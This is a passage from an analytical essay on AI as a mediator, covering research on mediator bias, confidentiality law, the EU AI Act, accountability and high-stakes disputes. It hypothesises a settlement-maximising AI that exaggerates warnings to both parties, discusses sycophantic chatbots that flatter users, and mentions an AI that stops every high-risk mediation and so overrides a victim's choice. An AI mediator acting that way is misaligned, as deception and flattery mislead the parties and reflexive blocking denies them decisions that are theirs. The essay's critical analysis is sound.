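Studies of civil wars partly support Kydd. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) summarises Svensson's own work on conflicts since 1989, in which mediators who had supported one side often did better than neutral ones. Those who had backed the government were especially good at getting settlements. His explanation concerns promises more than information. Governments fear that rebels will misuse any recognition and power they gain, and rebels can ease that fear by accepting a mediator from the government's side.

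In an earlier study of 124 peace agreements, *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009), biased mediators were also more likely to produce terms such as power sharing and security guarantees from outsiders. Svensson argued that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they have a reason to hurry the parties into a weaker agreement.

Other researchers disagree, as Menninga (2024) explains in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*. Burcu Savun argued in 2008 that what matters is how a mediator's ties to one side compare with its ties to the other. Robert Rauchhaus concluded that impartial mediators can sometimes reveal information credibly, and Bernd Beber concluded that biased mediators should be worse at it. The record is also hard to interpret because mediators don't get a random sample of wars, but tend to get the ones that the parties couldn't settle alone.

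Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In Kydd's 2003 model, an unbiased mediator doesn't care how the parties divide the prize, while Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers a division somewhere in the middle. But Kydd, Rauchhaus, and Alastair Smith and Allan Stam all found that a mediator who wants only peace has no credibility.

Menninga's own study suggests that a mediation team can be biased without favouring one side. In civil wars between 1989 and 2005, teams that included an ally of each side were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only if the teams were small. In *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators*, Stroup (2026) argues more broadly that mediators gain legitimacy within particular relationships and don't carry it from one conflict to the next, which is a concern for anyone hoping to sell one neutral mediator to everybody.

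### An AI built to maximise settlements

Kydd wrote about people and states, so applying his models to software is an inference. But an AI built to maximise settlements would closely resemble the mediator in his models who only wants peace. Settlements are easy to count, and a company could train its system on them or keep whichever version settled the most cases. If exaggerated warnings produce more settlements, choosing the version with the most settlements will favour exaggeration, even if nobody tells the software to lie.

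Such a system might tell Dana that Reyes is ready to go to court and tell Reyes the same about her, whatever either had said. If they knew how the company had built it, they would be wise to ignore its warnings, even the true ones. Otherwise, they might each give up too much. Like the hurried mediators Svensson describes, the system would also have no incentive to produce a good agreement. It would value "Reyes will pay soon" as highly as a clause with a date and interest for late payment.

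Kydd's work on vouching suggests a better target, which would count a broken agreement as worse than no agreement. An operator could check whether Reyes paid on time and whether both sides would still sign a month later. A company could also copy Menninga's balanced teams by giving each party its own AI agent. Dana's agent would have no reason to frighten her into a bad deal. But its information about Reyes would be limited to what he and his agent revealed, so Haig's problem would return in another form.

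### Instructions that anyone can read

Economists had already imagined a mediator without Kydd's problem, a machine that follows a published rule even when that means letting talks fail. Kydd dismissed this as unrealistic in world politics because a mediator who wants peace would abandon the rule as soon as following it risked a fight. Software, however, can be made to follow the rule even then.

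Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested such a program on 144 people. Pairs had to divide 100 points. If they failed, the total shrank to 70, and a strong player took all of it from a weak one, while equals split it. Players knew only their own strength, so weak ones were tempted to pose as strong. Each told the mediator privately whether they were strong or weak. In the version where half the players were strong, the program followed these rules, which stayed on the laboratory's screen throughout:

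- Both say weak: propose 50–50.
- One says strong: propose 70–30 five times in eight, and otherwise 50–50.
- Both say strong: propose 50–50 half the time, and otherwise refuse to mediate.

The refusals make bluffing risky for weak players. The random element in the second rule hides the opponent's answer, so a strong player who is offered 50 can't be sure the opponent is weak, and might as well accept. If everyone is honest and accepts what the program proposes, 87.5% of pairs avoid a fight.

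The program did make people more candid. Weak players admitted their weakness 57% of the time, compared with 31% when the two players messaged each other directly and 38% when another participant acted as mediator. But only 55% of pairs avoided a fight, about the same as with direct messages (57%). Strong players who had told the truth turned down more than a third of the 50–50 proposals. Casella and colleagues showed that accepting is a strong player's best choice only if they expect everyone to be completely honest.

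So a readable rule can encourage people to disclose a weakness, the first of the three ways Dana relies on a mediator, without making them accept the mediator's proposals. The human mediators were untrained and couldn't bind themselves to a rule, so a professional might have drawn out as much honesty as the program did.

A language model is harder to inspect than Casella's few lines of rules. Dana could read its instructions and still not know what it would write, and most operators don't publish them. In the experiment on warning labels and sycophantic AI, the researchers told the flattering chatbot not to disclose its instructions, so users could not rely on it to reveal them.

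### Why flattery makes a mediator less believable

An AI that tells everyone they are being reasonable is like the mediator who always says "low cost", since its praise carries no information. In Bergen and Kraus's first study, the AI affirmed students about twice as often as professional mediators did. Kydd's players recognize that the mediator's statements are uninformative and ignore them, but people seem to keep listening to a flattering chatbot.

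In the warning-label experiment, the warning about sycophancy reduced people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations but didn't reduce its influence on them. It also didn't make them feel less understood or cared for, and the researchers suggest that flattery may influence people through those feelings. Everyone talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment tested only the labels. For the effect of flattery, the paper cites a 2026 article in *Science*, also led by Myra Cheng, in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to mend a conflict.

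Flattery is hard to remove because people like it. The same paper cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which users preferred sycophantic systems to ones that pushed back. It also cites a 2026 article in *Nature* reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Parties want warmth from a mediator too, so an operator who tunes an AI mediator to its users' ratings could make it more popular but less trustworthy.

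### The same treatment for both sides

An operator can test software for favouritism by running Dana's dispute a hundred times, then swapping the names, the order of the messages or who is the landlord, and seeing whether the proposals change. This would be impossible with a human mediator, who would remember the first run.

Without such tests, there is little reason to assume that software treats people alike. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models' judgments shifted with the length of a text and the order in which texts were presented. Reyes could then gain an advantage by writing more or filing first.

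People have biases of their own. Li and colleagues had 50 people judge real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Those who judged alone favoured the more powerful side in five ways, for example when a business cited its rights, threatened a penalty or offered compensation. Others also saw suggestions labelled as AI. These suggestions eased most of the biases but strengthened one and added another. The researchers had prepared them from the judgments of human moderators, so the result shows how people respond to advice they think is from an AI, but not how fair an AI's own advice would be. The participants were also deciding who was right, which a mediator doesn't do.

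Even equal treatment can look like taking sides. Svensson points out that when one side is much weaker, treating both alike can leave it unable to negotiate, while helping it catch up looks partial. Norway helped the Tamil Tigers build up their side of the peace process in Sri Lanka, and many in the Sinhalese majority concluded that it favoured the rebels. Reyes already knows tenancy law, so if an AI explained it to Dana, he could make the same complaint, but if it explained nothing, he would keep his advantage.

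### A record that others can check

Someone who sees many of a mediator's cases can catch it exaggerating, though no single party can. In the prize example, an honest mediator would say "low cost" in 34% of disputes. The chance of it saying so in five disputes in a row is less than 1 in 200, so a mediator who always said "low cost" would soon stand out. A mediator who exaggerated in only a tenth of the cases where it should have said "high cost" would say "low cost" in about 41% of disputes. An auditor would need roughly 400 disputes to tell that rate reliably from 34%. A human mediator might take years to handle that many, while a busy online service could do it in a day.

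Real auditors wouldn't know the honest rate in advance. They could estimate it from failed mediations by checking how often a party who was supposedly ready to go to court actually went. The record would also apply only to the version of the software that produced it. A human mediator's reputation follows the person throughout a career, but an operator can replace its model overnight and keep the old name and statistics.

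### Secrets that the software deletes

Human mediators can promise to keep Dana's $1,000 limit secret, but they can't delete it from memory as software might. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read, and can certify which program is running there. Dana and Reyes could each enter their limit, and the program could propose a figure and then delete both limits. This would protect Dana from a curious employee regardless of confidentiality law, though researchers have extracted data from some sealed areas.

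Deleting a secret doesn't help if the proposal reveals it. Suppose the published rule is to propose the midpoint between Dana's limit of $1,000 and Reyes's limit of $1,300. When the program proposes $1,150, Dana can double it, subtract her own figure and find that Reyes would have paid $1,300. She could then reject the proposal and hold out for more. If the program instead picked a random figure between the two limits, she would learn only that Reyes would pay at least that much. But Casella's program also used chance to hide what the other side had said, and many players rejected its proposals.

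A published rule is also easier to exploit. If Dana enters $1,200, the program proposes $1,250, and she gains $100 by lying. If Reyes understates his limit too and enters $1,100, the program reports an impasse. Reyes may be better at exploiting the rule than Dana, because a landlord with many flats can learn from each dispute how the software responds, while Dana will probably use it once.

Deleting the messages also makes them impossible to audit. The sealed program could release only totals, such as how often it gave a warning. That would keep the messages secret and still allow an audit, but Dana would have no evidence if she believed the mediator had misled her in her own case.

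### The operator's interests

All these safeguards depend on whoever runs the software, and the operator usually has a stake in the result. A court may want to clear its backlog, and an online marketplace may want to keep its sellers. A company that charges per settlement has the incentive Kydd warned about, and the family mediators' standards already forbid human mediators to take such fees. Casella's program worked on weak players partly because it sometimes refused to mediate, and an operator that advertised its settlement rate would be tempted to remove the refusals.

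The risk is greatest when one side is a regular customer. If a landlords' association paid for the service, the operator would have a reason to please Reyes and little reason to please Dana, who may never use it again. In Kydd's model, the fear of losing future work keeps a mediator honest, but here the future work would come from one side only. Dana could read all the software's instructions without learning about this arrangement, which would be in the operator's contract with the association.

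## Who answers for an AI mediator, and are its secrets safe?

Dana would worry less about an operator that depended on landlords for its income if she had somewhere to complain when the mediator leaked her limit or misled her. The law, a profession and a named person all back a human mediator's promises. AI mediators have less of this backing, mainly because legislators wrote the rules on mediation with human mediators in mind.

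### Does the mediation privilege cover software?

The mediator's duty of confidentiality would not by itself stop Reyes's lawyer from calling the mediator as a witness and asking what Dana would have accepted. That requires a privilege, a right to keep what people said in mediation out of a later court case.

About a dozen US states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, which creates a legal privilege for what people say in mediation. The mediation trainer Ron Kelly explains who can use it in *Coming to Your State Soon?* The parties can block evidence of anything said in the mediation. The mediator can refuse to testify and can block evidence of the mediator's own statements. Other participants can block only evidence of their own statements.

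Whether this protection covers an AI mediator's conversations depends on the definitions. The *Illinois Uniform Mediation Act* defines mediation as a process in which "a mediator facilitates communication and negotiation", and a mediator as "an individual". "Individual" almost certainly means a human being, because the drafters used "person" when they wanted to include companies and government agencies, as the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act* shows. Under a literal reading, Dana's private session with a chatbot has no mediator, so it is not a mediation and carries no privilege.

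A court might still protect her. The Maine Legislature's bill also covers mediation "provided by a person that holds itself out as providing mediation", so a company can offer the service. The company could name an employee as the mediator and call the software that employee's tool. That argument would be plausible if the employee read the messages and approved each proposal, but much less so if the employee were nominally in charge of ten thousand chats a week.

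California law may be more favorable to AI mediators. *Evidence Code section 1115* defines a mediator as "a neutral person", and the code elsewhere counts companies as persons, so a company that runs an AI mediator could argue that the company itself is the mediator.

Without the privilege, Dana would have the weaker protection of Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form. The rule bars people from using settlement offers to prove what a claim is worth, so Reyes could not show a judge her $1,000 figure as evidence that she had a weak case. But it does not stop him from demanding the chat log before trial, and it lets people use such statements for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased.

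### What judges made of chatbots in 2026

Several US judges ruled in 2026 on whether conversations with chatbots are protected. The cases concerned people preparing for lawsuits, not mediation, but they show how courts treat what people type to chatbots. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* (2026) counts at least eight opinions in about four months, and no appeal court had reviewed any of them.

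Most of them depended on two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice, and people can lose it by sharing those requests with an outsider. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit, and people generally lose that protection only by letting the material reach their opponent.

| Case | Who used the AI | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* | A criminal defendant, without his lawyer's direction | Neither protection applied |
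| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | A plaintiff with no lawyer | Work product |
| *Morgan v. V2X* | A plaintiff with no lawyer | Work product, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* | A company's representative | Mostly work product |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | A defendant with no lawyer | The judge quashed a subpoena to OpenAI |

The *Heppner* judge reasoned that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is not an attorney and that, under its privacy policy, the defendant's messages were not confidential. In *Warner*, the judge called chatbots "tools, not persons", so using one did not amount to disclosing information to an opponent. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (2026) defends the *Heppner* approach to privilege on the grounds that people using such software are talking to something.

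Treating an AI mediator as either a tool or a listener does not help it much. A mere tool can hardly be the individual who conducts a mediation. If the software is more like a listener, the parties have confided in an outsider that the Uniform Mediation Act does not recognise as a mediator. The work-product doctrine is also a poor fit, because a mediator's job includes carrying messages to the opponent.

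*Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 in Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman. Tillman had let an AI agent read a folder on his own computer that held Airbnb's confidential files, and he argued that he had uploaded nothing. The judge held that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files to it. A court order allowed that only if Tillman first certified certain safeguards in writing, including that he could delete the files from the AI tool. He conceded that he could not vouch for the provider's own retention and backup systems. A human mediator who lets a similar agent read the case file would have the same trouble promising the parties that nobody else holds a copy.

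Courts can demand the provider's copies. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), a US federal judge refused to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia. A human mediator could not have kept everything in such a case secret either, because the Uniform Mediation Act's privilege does not cover threats of violence. But many mediators destroy their notes after a case, while a software company may keep every word unless it has built its system to delete the records.

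Better protection tends to cost more. In *Morgan*, the judge allowed the parties to put confidential material into an AI only if the contract barred the provider from training on the material or disclosing it, and let the parties have it deleted. The judge acknowledged that this excluded most cheap consumer tools and could disadvantage people without lawyers. Reyes might pay for a service that meets those terms, while Dana would probably use whatever was free.

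### Can a mediator lose the privilege by using AI?

Kelly (2026), in *Does a Mediator Blow Privilege By Using AI?*, considers a mediator who puts confidential case information into an AI tool to produce a timeline. Kelly thinks California courts would protect the timeline in a civil case. The state bars mediation communications from evidence as a matter of public policy, and its Supreme Court held in 2008 that people do not give up this protection by their conduct alone. Kelly warns that the protection does not extend to criminal cases and that federal judges sometimes decline to apply it.

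In states that protect mediation with a privilege, Kelly thinks a judge could find that the mediator had waived it by accepting terms of service that let the company read, train on or share the material. The Uniform Mediation Act offers some reassurance because it requires all the parties to waive their privilege expressly, and Dana never agreed to the mediator's software contract. A mediator could avoid the argument by asking both sides first.

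The parties can also break confidentiality themselves. Kim, in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, says mediation depends on the caucus remaining a "vault", and warns that parties may paste settlement proposals and case files into commercial AI systems. If Reyes asked a chatbot whether Dana's offer was any good, Reyes would be disclosing it outside the mediation, even though the mediator had kept every promise.

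### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to risk and puts the strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk AI that helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It also lists AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes out of court.

Most AI mediators would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, under which the classification depends on whether the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitrator's award does, so AI that helps an arbitrator apply the law will usually be high-risk. AI used in mediation typically isn't, because a mediation's outcome does not bind anyone by itself. The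 draft was open to comment until 23 July.

The distinction produces odd results. An AI that predicts what a court would deduct for a scratched floor does the same legal analysis whether it is mediating or advising an arbitrator, and Dana may rely on it just as heavily. Once she signs, the settlement is a contract, and EU countries let parties ask to make a mediated agreement enforceable like a judgment. The draft leaves the question of legal effects to national law, so the answer could differ between countries.

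A service that mediates first, then decides the dispute if the parties fail to settle, would be harder to exempt. In its worked examples for courts, the European Commission assesses a system with several functions as a whole. If it did the same here, the decision-making function would probably make the entire service high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage and test for risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements before the system reaches the market. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments dated 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like these. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then must comply only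 if someone substantially modifies them later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The law firm CMS notes that chatbots must tell users they are dealing with an AI, and this duty covers AI mediators whether or not they are high-risk. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). A service in the EU therefore could not wait until the end to reveal the AI, as Hale and Gratch did in their experiment.

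### What the profession asks of mediators

Under the 2005 *Model Standards*, a mediator should be competent and impartial, disclose conflicts of interest, and withdraw when staying on would compromise the mediator's integrity. Software can meet some of these standards. Its operator can test its competence, check it for favouritism, and publish who pays for the service. Withdrawal is harder, because somebody has to notice that a session has gone wrong and care more about that than about finishing it.

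Prince argues in *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* that human neutrality, though imperfect, rests on professional standards and ethical obligations, while nobody can assume that an AI is neutral. Prince says mediators must now ensure that their online platforms are secure and that the parties understand the risks of AI tools. The International Bar Association's Mediation Committee is among the bodies Prince names as having produced guidance. These duties, like those of the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts, fall on a human who uses AI, which leaves open who would owe them if no human mediator were present.

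Professional backing for human mediators is also weaker than it sounds. Most US states don't license private mediators, so anyone can work as one, and the *Model Standards* aren't legally binding unless a court or regulator adopts them. A court or professional body can drop a bad mediator from its list, but that person may keep mediating elsewhere.

### Who pays for a mistake?

Suppose a mediator tells Dana that Reyes has a $700 estimate for the floor when the estimate is really $300. She settles for $1,100, though she would otherwise have held out for $1,500. To recover the $400 from a human mediator, she would have to prove that the mediator was negligent and that Reyes would have paid more. Some US courts also give the mediators they appoint immunity from such claims. Even a strong case would cost more than $400 to bring, so liability does little to protect people in small disputes.

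An AI's operator could owe Dana the same $400. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. That defence would presumably fail for a mediation service too, but the service's terms could limit what it owes or rule out group claims.

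If the software misread estimates in the same way in 10,000 disputes, the losses would total $4 million, enough to interest a regulator or a law firm willing to sue on everyone's behalf. Similar mistakes by a human mediator would probably never come to light. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, would not help Dana, because they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for a bad bargain.

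### Services that already use AI

Some dispute services already rely on AI. In *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, Sullivan, Shack and Henry list chatbots that give legal information, tools that help parties prepare, and tools that draft demand letters or mediate issues, such as Dyspute.ai. Prince adds Smartsettle and Cybersettle, which use predictive analytics to find areas of agreement and generate settlement options.

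The American Arbitration Association went further with an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. According to Sullivan and colleagues, the software analyzes the submissions and reaches a determination, which a human reviews. Courts overturn arbitrators' awards only on narrow grounds, so this AI has much more power than a mediator.

Yet the arrangement gives the parties an institution and a person who answer for the result, which a stand-alone AI mediator may not. How useful the review is depends on how often the reviewer disagrees with the draft. In the study of Chinese customer disputes, people's judgments shifted when they saw suggestions they thought came from an AI, and an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft might be influenced too.

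### Is accountability what the AI lacks?

On one view, an AI mediator's lack of a body matters far less than the lack of consequences if it leaks a secret. A human mediator knows that they could lose clients, income and their good name by leaking Dana's limit. Software loses nothing, even if it is put in a robot. One of the Taiwanese students who tried the Spritz chatbot made much the same complaint.

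Others would reply that an institution can supply the consequences. People already rely on mediators they did not choose and know little about, such as the court service's telephone mediators in England and Wales. If they trust anything, they trust the court. A court or arbitration association that offered an AI mediator could name a responsible official, hear complaints, pay for proven mistakes and reopen a settlement that rested on a false report. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a similar safeguard for consumer disputes, a right to ask a person to review the outcome of an automated procedure.

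This reply works best for mistakes that someone can prove afterwards, and less well when the institution's own interests cause the problem. A court's human mediator can refuse when a manager wants more settlements, or can stop a session in which one side is bullying the other. If the court tunes its software to settle more cases, nobody in the session is in a position to object. Responsibility may also be divided among the company that trained the model, the company that built the service and the court that bought it, each with a reason to blame the others.

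Sullivan and colleagues ask how mediation programmes would repair harm to people without lawyers. They worry about a two-tier system in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets a standard AI process. Having a person follow each session and take responsibility for it would address much of the objection about accountability, but it would also use up most of the savings that make an AI mediator attractive in a dispute over an $1,800 deposit.

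## Should AI mediate when the stakes are high?

In a war or a violent marriage, a human mediator's fee is small compared with the harm a failed mediation can do, so saving money is a much weaker reason to use AI there than it is for Dana's deposit.

A dispute has high stakes when one side might injure or kill the other, or when the terms are hard to undo, as when an army gives up a hill or a parent gives up custody. The stakes are also high when one side has so much power that the other's consent means little, or when the agreement is worthless unless somebody enforces it. Wars usually have all four features, and so do many separations after abuse. A serious complaint at work, such as one about harassment by a manager, seldom leads to violence. But the worker has much less power than the employer, may lose a career, and depends on the employer to carry out any agreement.

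These features also make AI mediators hard to test. If 100 mediations pass without a violent incident, the true rate of incidents could be as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 mediations without an incident. Nobody can run that many trial peace talks, though an online service for parcel complaints could handle 3,000 cases in a day.

### What mediators bring to a war besides talk

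The political scientist Jacob Bercovitch and his colleagues found that about 55% of mediation efforts between states failed, while 27% produced a partial settlement, 8% a ceasefire and 6% a full settlement. In civil wars, 38% of efforts failed and 31% led to a partial or full settlement.

AI may find it hard to improve on these figures, because many efforts probably fail for reasons that better messages would not fix, such as a general who expects to win. An improvement would also be hard to show in a trial. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 45% to 55% would take roughly 390 mediations with AI and 390 without.

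Mediators in wars also offer things that have little to do with conversation. Some have leverage, meaning they can reward a side for agreeing or punish it for refusing. Some can guarantee an agreement with money, inspectors or soldiers. Others have access to people who will not meet anyone else, or personal ties that make a leader willing to listen.

Neither the United States nor Iran would act first in the deal that freed 52 American hostages in January 1981, so they relied on Algeria, which both accepted as a mediator, to guarantee the exchange. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian money into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, which could release it only after Algeria certified that the hostages had left Iran. Software could have held the money and followed that rule, but it could not have stood at the airport and counted the hostages, and both governments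 had to trust whoever did so to report honestly.

Personal ties can also do harm. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. One had worked in a school where Central American and Armenian students kept fighting. To build rapport, he brought in a junior colleague who shared the Central American students' background. The colleague chatted with them in Spanish slang and then told them off, and the Armenian students withdrew. An AI mediator would not have shared a background with either group, so it would have built less rapport but also appeared less partial.

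### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter hosted Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Egyptian President Anwar Sadat at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. Israel and Egypt had fought four wars in 30 years, and Israel still held Egypt's Sinai peninsula. Carter first had the two men talk face to face, but they argued so bitterly that after the third day he kept them largely apart. They stayed another ten days, in cabins a short walk from each other.

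Carter's team wrote a draft agreement, asked each side separately what was wrong with it and revised it, repeating the process through about 23 drafts. Roger Fisher and William Ury later described this "one-text procedure" in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. Leaders can criticise a mediator's draft without conceding anything, but they may look weak at home if they accept a rival's proposal. Begin and Sadat had to say yes or no only at the end.

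The procedure also helped the Americans find a trade. Israel mainly wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border, and Egypt mainly wanted its land back. The final text returned the Sinai to Egypt and limited the forces Egypt could station there.

Software could do much of this work. The Habermas Machine already drafts a statement, collects private criticism and redrafts, and a language model could write 23 drafts in an hour. But faster drafting probably wouldn't have shortened the talks, because Begin had publicly opposed giving up Israel's settlements in the Sinai and needed time, and eventually a vote in Israel's parliament, to accept their removal.

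Two episodes near the end depended on Carter himself. On the eleventh day, Sadat packed to leave because he feared that Israel would reject the deal and then treat his concessions as the starting point for the next talks. Carter went to Sadat's cabin and told him that walking out would damage both their friendship and Egypt's relations with the United States. Carter also promised that if either side rejected any part of the agreement, none of the concessions would stand, and Sadat stayed.

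An AI could have offered the same rule and deleted its record of the concessions if the talks failed, but the people who had heard them would still have remembered them. Sadat was relying on an American president to say publicly, perhaps years later, that Egypt's offers no longer counted.

On the last day at Camp David, Begin objected to an American letter about the status of Jerusalem and refused to sign the accords. Carter brought him photographs of the three leaders, inscribed by name to each of Begin's grandchildren, and Begin was visibly moved as he read the names. Carter had also rewritten the letter so that it only referred to earlier American statements, and Begin accepted the new version. Because the letter changed too, nobody can tell how much the photographs mattered, though the story is often told as proof of the power of a personal gesture.

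The guarantees are easier to credit. The United States promised to help build two air bases in Israel to replace the ones Israel was giving up in the Sinai, and paid billions of dollars in aid to Israel and Egypt after they signed a peace treaty in 1979. When the UN could not agree to send a force to the Sinai, the United States organised one and contributed soldiers. A mediator without a state behind it, whether human or AI, could not have made those promises.

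Better records might have prevented a quarrel after Camp David. Carter left believing that Begin had agreed to build no new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza while talks on Palestinian self-rule continued. Begin said he had promised to stop for only three months. If a note-taker, human or AI, had read the same wording back to both men on the night they discussed it, they might have discovered the disagreement, but that might also have prevented the deal.

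### How people already use AI in peace processes

The best-documented use is consulting the public. In June 2020, the UN envoy's office for Yemen asked more than 500 Yemenis for their views in an online dialogue, and the UN mission in Libya later held similar dialogues with about 1,000 people. Participants type answers to open questions and vote on a sample of other people's answers. The software then estimates how each person would have voted on the answers they didn't see. If 1,000 people write one answer each and rate 20 others, the software has to estimate about 98% of the votes.

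A mediator can use such an online dialogue to learn what many people outside the talks would accept, but it leaves out people without internet access. The UN envoys still did the mediating.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes online dialogues held between April and July 2024 with about 138 people from both sides. Language models helped turn the participants' answers into joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side supported the final statements. The result shows that the method can work during a war, but the participants already worked for peace and had no army or territory to bargain with.

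*Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, describes AI as only beginning to support peace mediation, including public consultations. It argues that a summary of people's needs and opinions helps only if all the parties accept how it was produced. That standard is difficult to meet when software has estimated most of the votes. ACCORD also warns that relying on chatbots could make parties less willing to do the hard work of putting their own grievances into words. At Camp David, the leaders did some of that work when they explained what was wrong with each draft.

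On 24 November 2026, the UN Security Council debated how new technology might strengthen early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Council that technology can support mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust on which peace depends, as Arcia (2026) reported in *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz*. He also warned that a manipulated voice message or video could derail a peace process. "Parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace," he said, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

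Fake recordings weaken one argument for mediating remotely. Sadat knew the man in his cabin was Carter. A commander who receives a voice message from a mediator may now have to check that it is real before deciding whether to believe it. Meeting in person easily solves that problem, and so does a code or a second channel agreed on beforehand.

Negotiators also use AI for their own side. *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (24 Канал, 2026) reports that Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of Russian president Vladimir Putin, told a conference in Moscow that he uses AI on drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. He described asking it how to make the agreement reflect Russia's position more fully and with better arguments. This is advocacy of the kind any lawyer or adviser would provide. But if both sides do it, a mediator will receive longer and better-argued objections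 to each draft, and it may become harder to tell which ones matter to the leader and which the AI merely suggested.

Mediators are also learning to use AI tools. The Open Knowledge Foundation's newsletter *A Peace Negotiator's Guide to AI* (2026) announced a course on AI for conflict mediators.

### When one partner fears the other

In family cases, a mediator first has to find out whether one partner is afraid of the other. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched an AI that would interview each partner privately, study their words, voices and faces, and warn the mediator of abuse. They used the design to work out what might go wrong, and never built the system.

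They note that existing screening tools for violence between partners can detect as few as 30% of cases. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 separating couples have a history of serious abuse. A tool that detects 30% of them would flag 60 and miss 140. Even with no false alarms, about 15% of the 940 couples it passed would have such a history, compared with 20% before screening, so a mediator could not take a clear result as proof of safety.

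The errors might also favour the abuser. An experienced abuser can seem calm and reasonable, while a frightened partner may hesitate, contradict herself or sound hostile. Software that judges people by how they speak could rate the abuser as more cooperative.

Human mediators miss abuse as well. One mediator interviewed thought a 30-minute session had gone well until the husband sent a message saying that his wife was verbally abusive. The mediator said she would not have noticed otherwise. Garcia Ayala and colleagues doubt that people would trust an AI enough to tell it such a thing. They may be right, but the husband told the mediator in writing after the session, so a private text channel may have made it easier.

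Even when an AI correctly detects abuse, stopping the mediation may not be the right response. A divorce mediator in the study sometimes takes cases with signs of violence because the victim understands the risks and wants to finish quickly. The victim may knowingly accept less than a court would award to avoid a long fight that keeps her married. An AI that automatically stopped every mediation with a high risk score would take that choice away from her. A human mediator can also misjudge such a case, but can ask her in private what she wants and why.

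The family mediation profession mostly accepts AI as an assistant but opposes it as a substitute. An article from AFCC Ontario sums up that position in its title, *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist*. In November 2026 the Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, urged separating couples not to rely on AI chatbots for life-changing decisions. It said mediators were seeing more couples who had asked chatbots about parenting, money and property when they needed the judgement of a trained, accountable professional.

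The Council's members would lose work if couples preferred software, and its warning is about chatbots that advise one person rather than mediate between two. The warning is still reasonable, because a parent who asks a chatbot about a custody dispute tells it only one side and may get back a more confident version of that side. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) describes a report that similarly warns that AI tools used by people in family court cases could undermine efforts to calm the conflict.

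### Serious complaints at work

*Comparing a Human Mediator with a Mediationbot in Discernment* (Rowe, 2026) argues for human mediators in workplace disputes. Mary Rowe of MIT has long studied organisational ombuds, the neutral staff members who hear complaints in confidence. The paper compares human and AI mediators on discernment, which means working out with someone what they really want.

It argues that people seldom state their interests as a list. A worker may say that she doesn't care about a job title and then mention it five more times. A human mediator can notice this, gently suggest that she feels excluded, and drop the idea if she disagrees. A human who knows the organisation also knows which managers protect each other. Many workers might hide shame, anger or fear of retaliation from a bot, especially one their employer controls. In the comparison, the bots' strengths are consistency,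 speed and skill at applying written rules.

The comparison is credited to "AI with assistance from Mary Rowe" and appears in a collection intended to show the value of ombuds. It does not test its arguments. Some evidence instead favors AI. Bergen and Kraus's AI estimated students' preferences more accurately than professional mediators did, and people in a health-screening experiment were less afraid to disclose things when they thought they were talking to a computer.

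Neither result resolves the point about employers. The students had no reason to hide how they felt about quiet hours, and the people in the health screening thought nobody was watching. A worker who reports her manager to her employer's software has good reason to think someone is watching. An outside service that never shows the employer individual conversations might change that, but she would have to believe its promise of privacy before she had any evidence for it.

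The human advantage also depends on independence. A mediator who knows every manager can understand the politics behind a complaint, but may be friendly with the person it is about.

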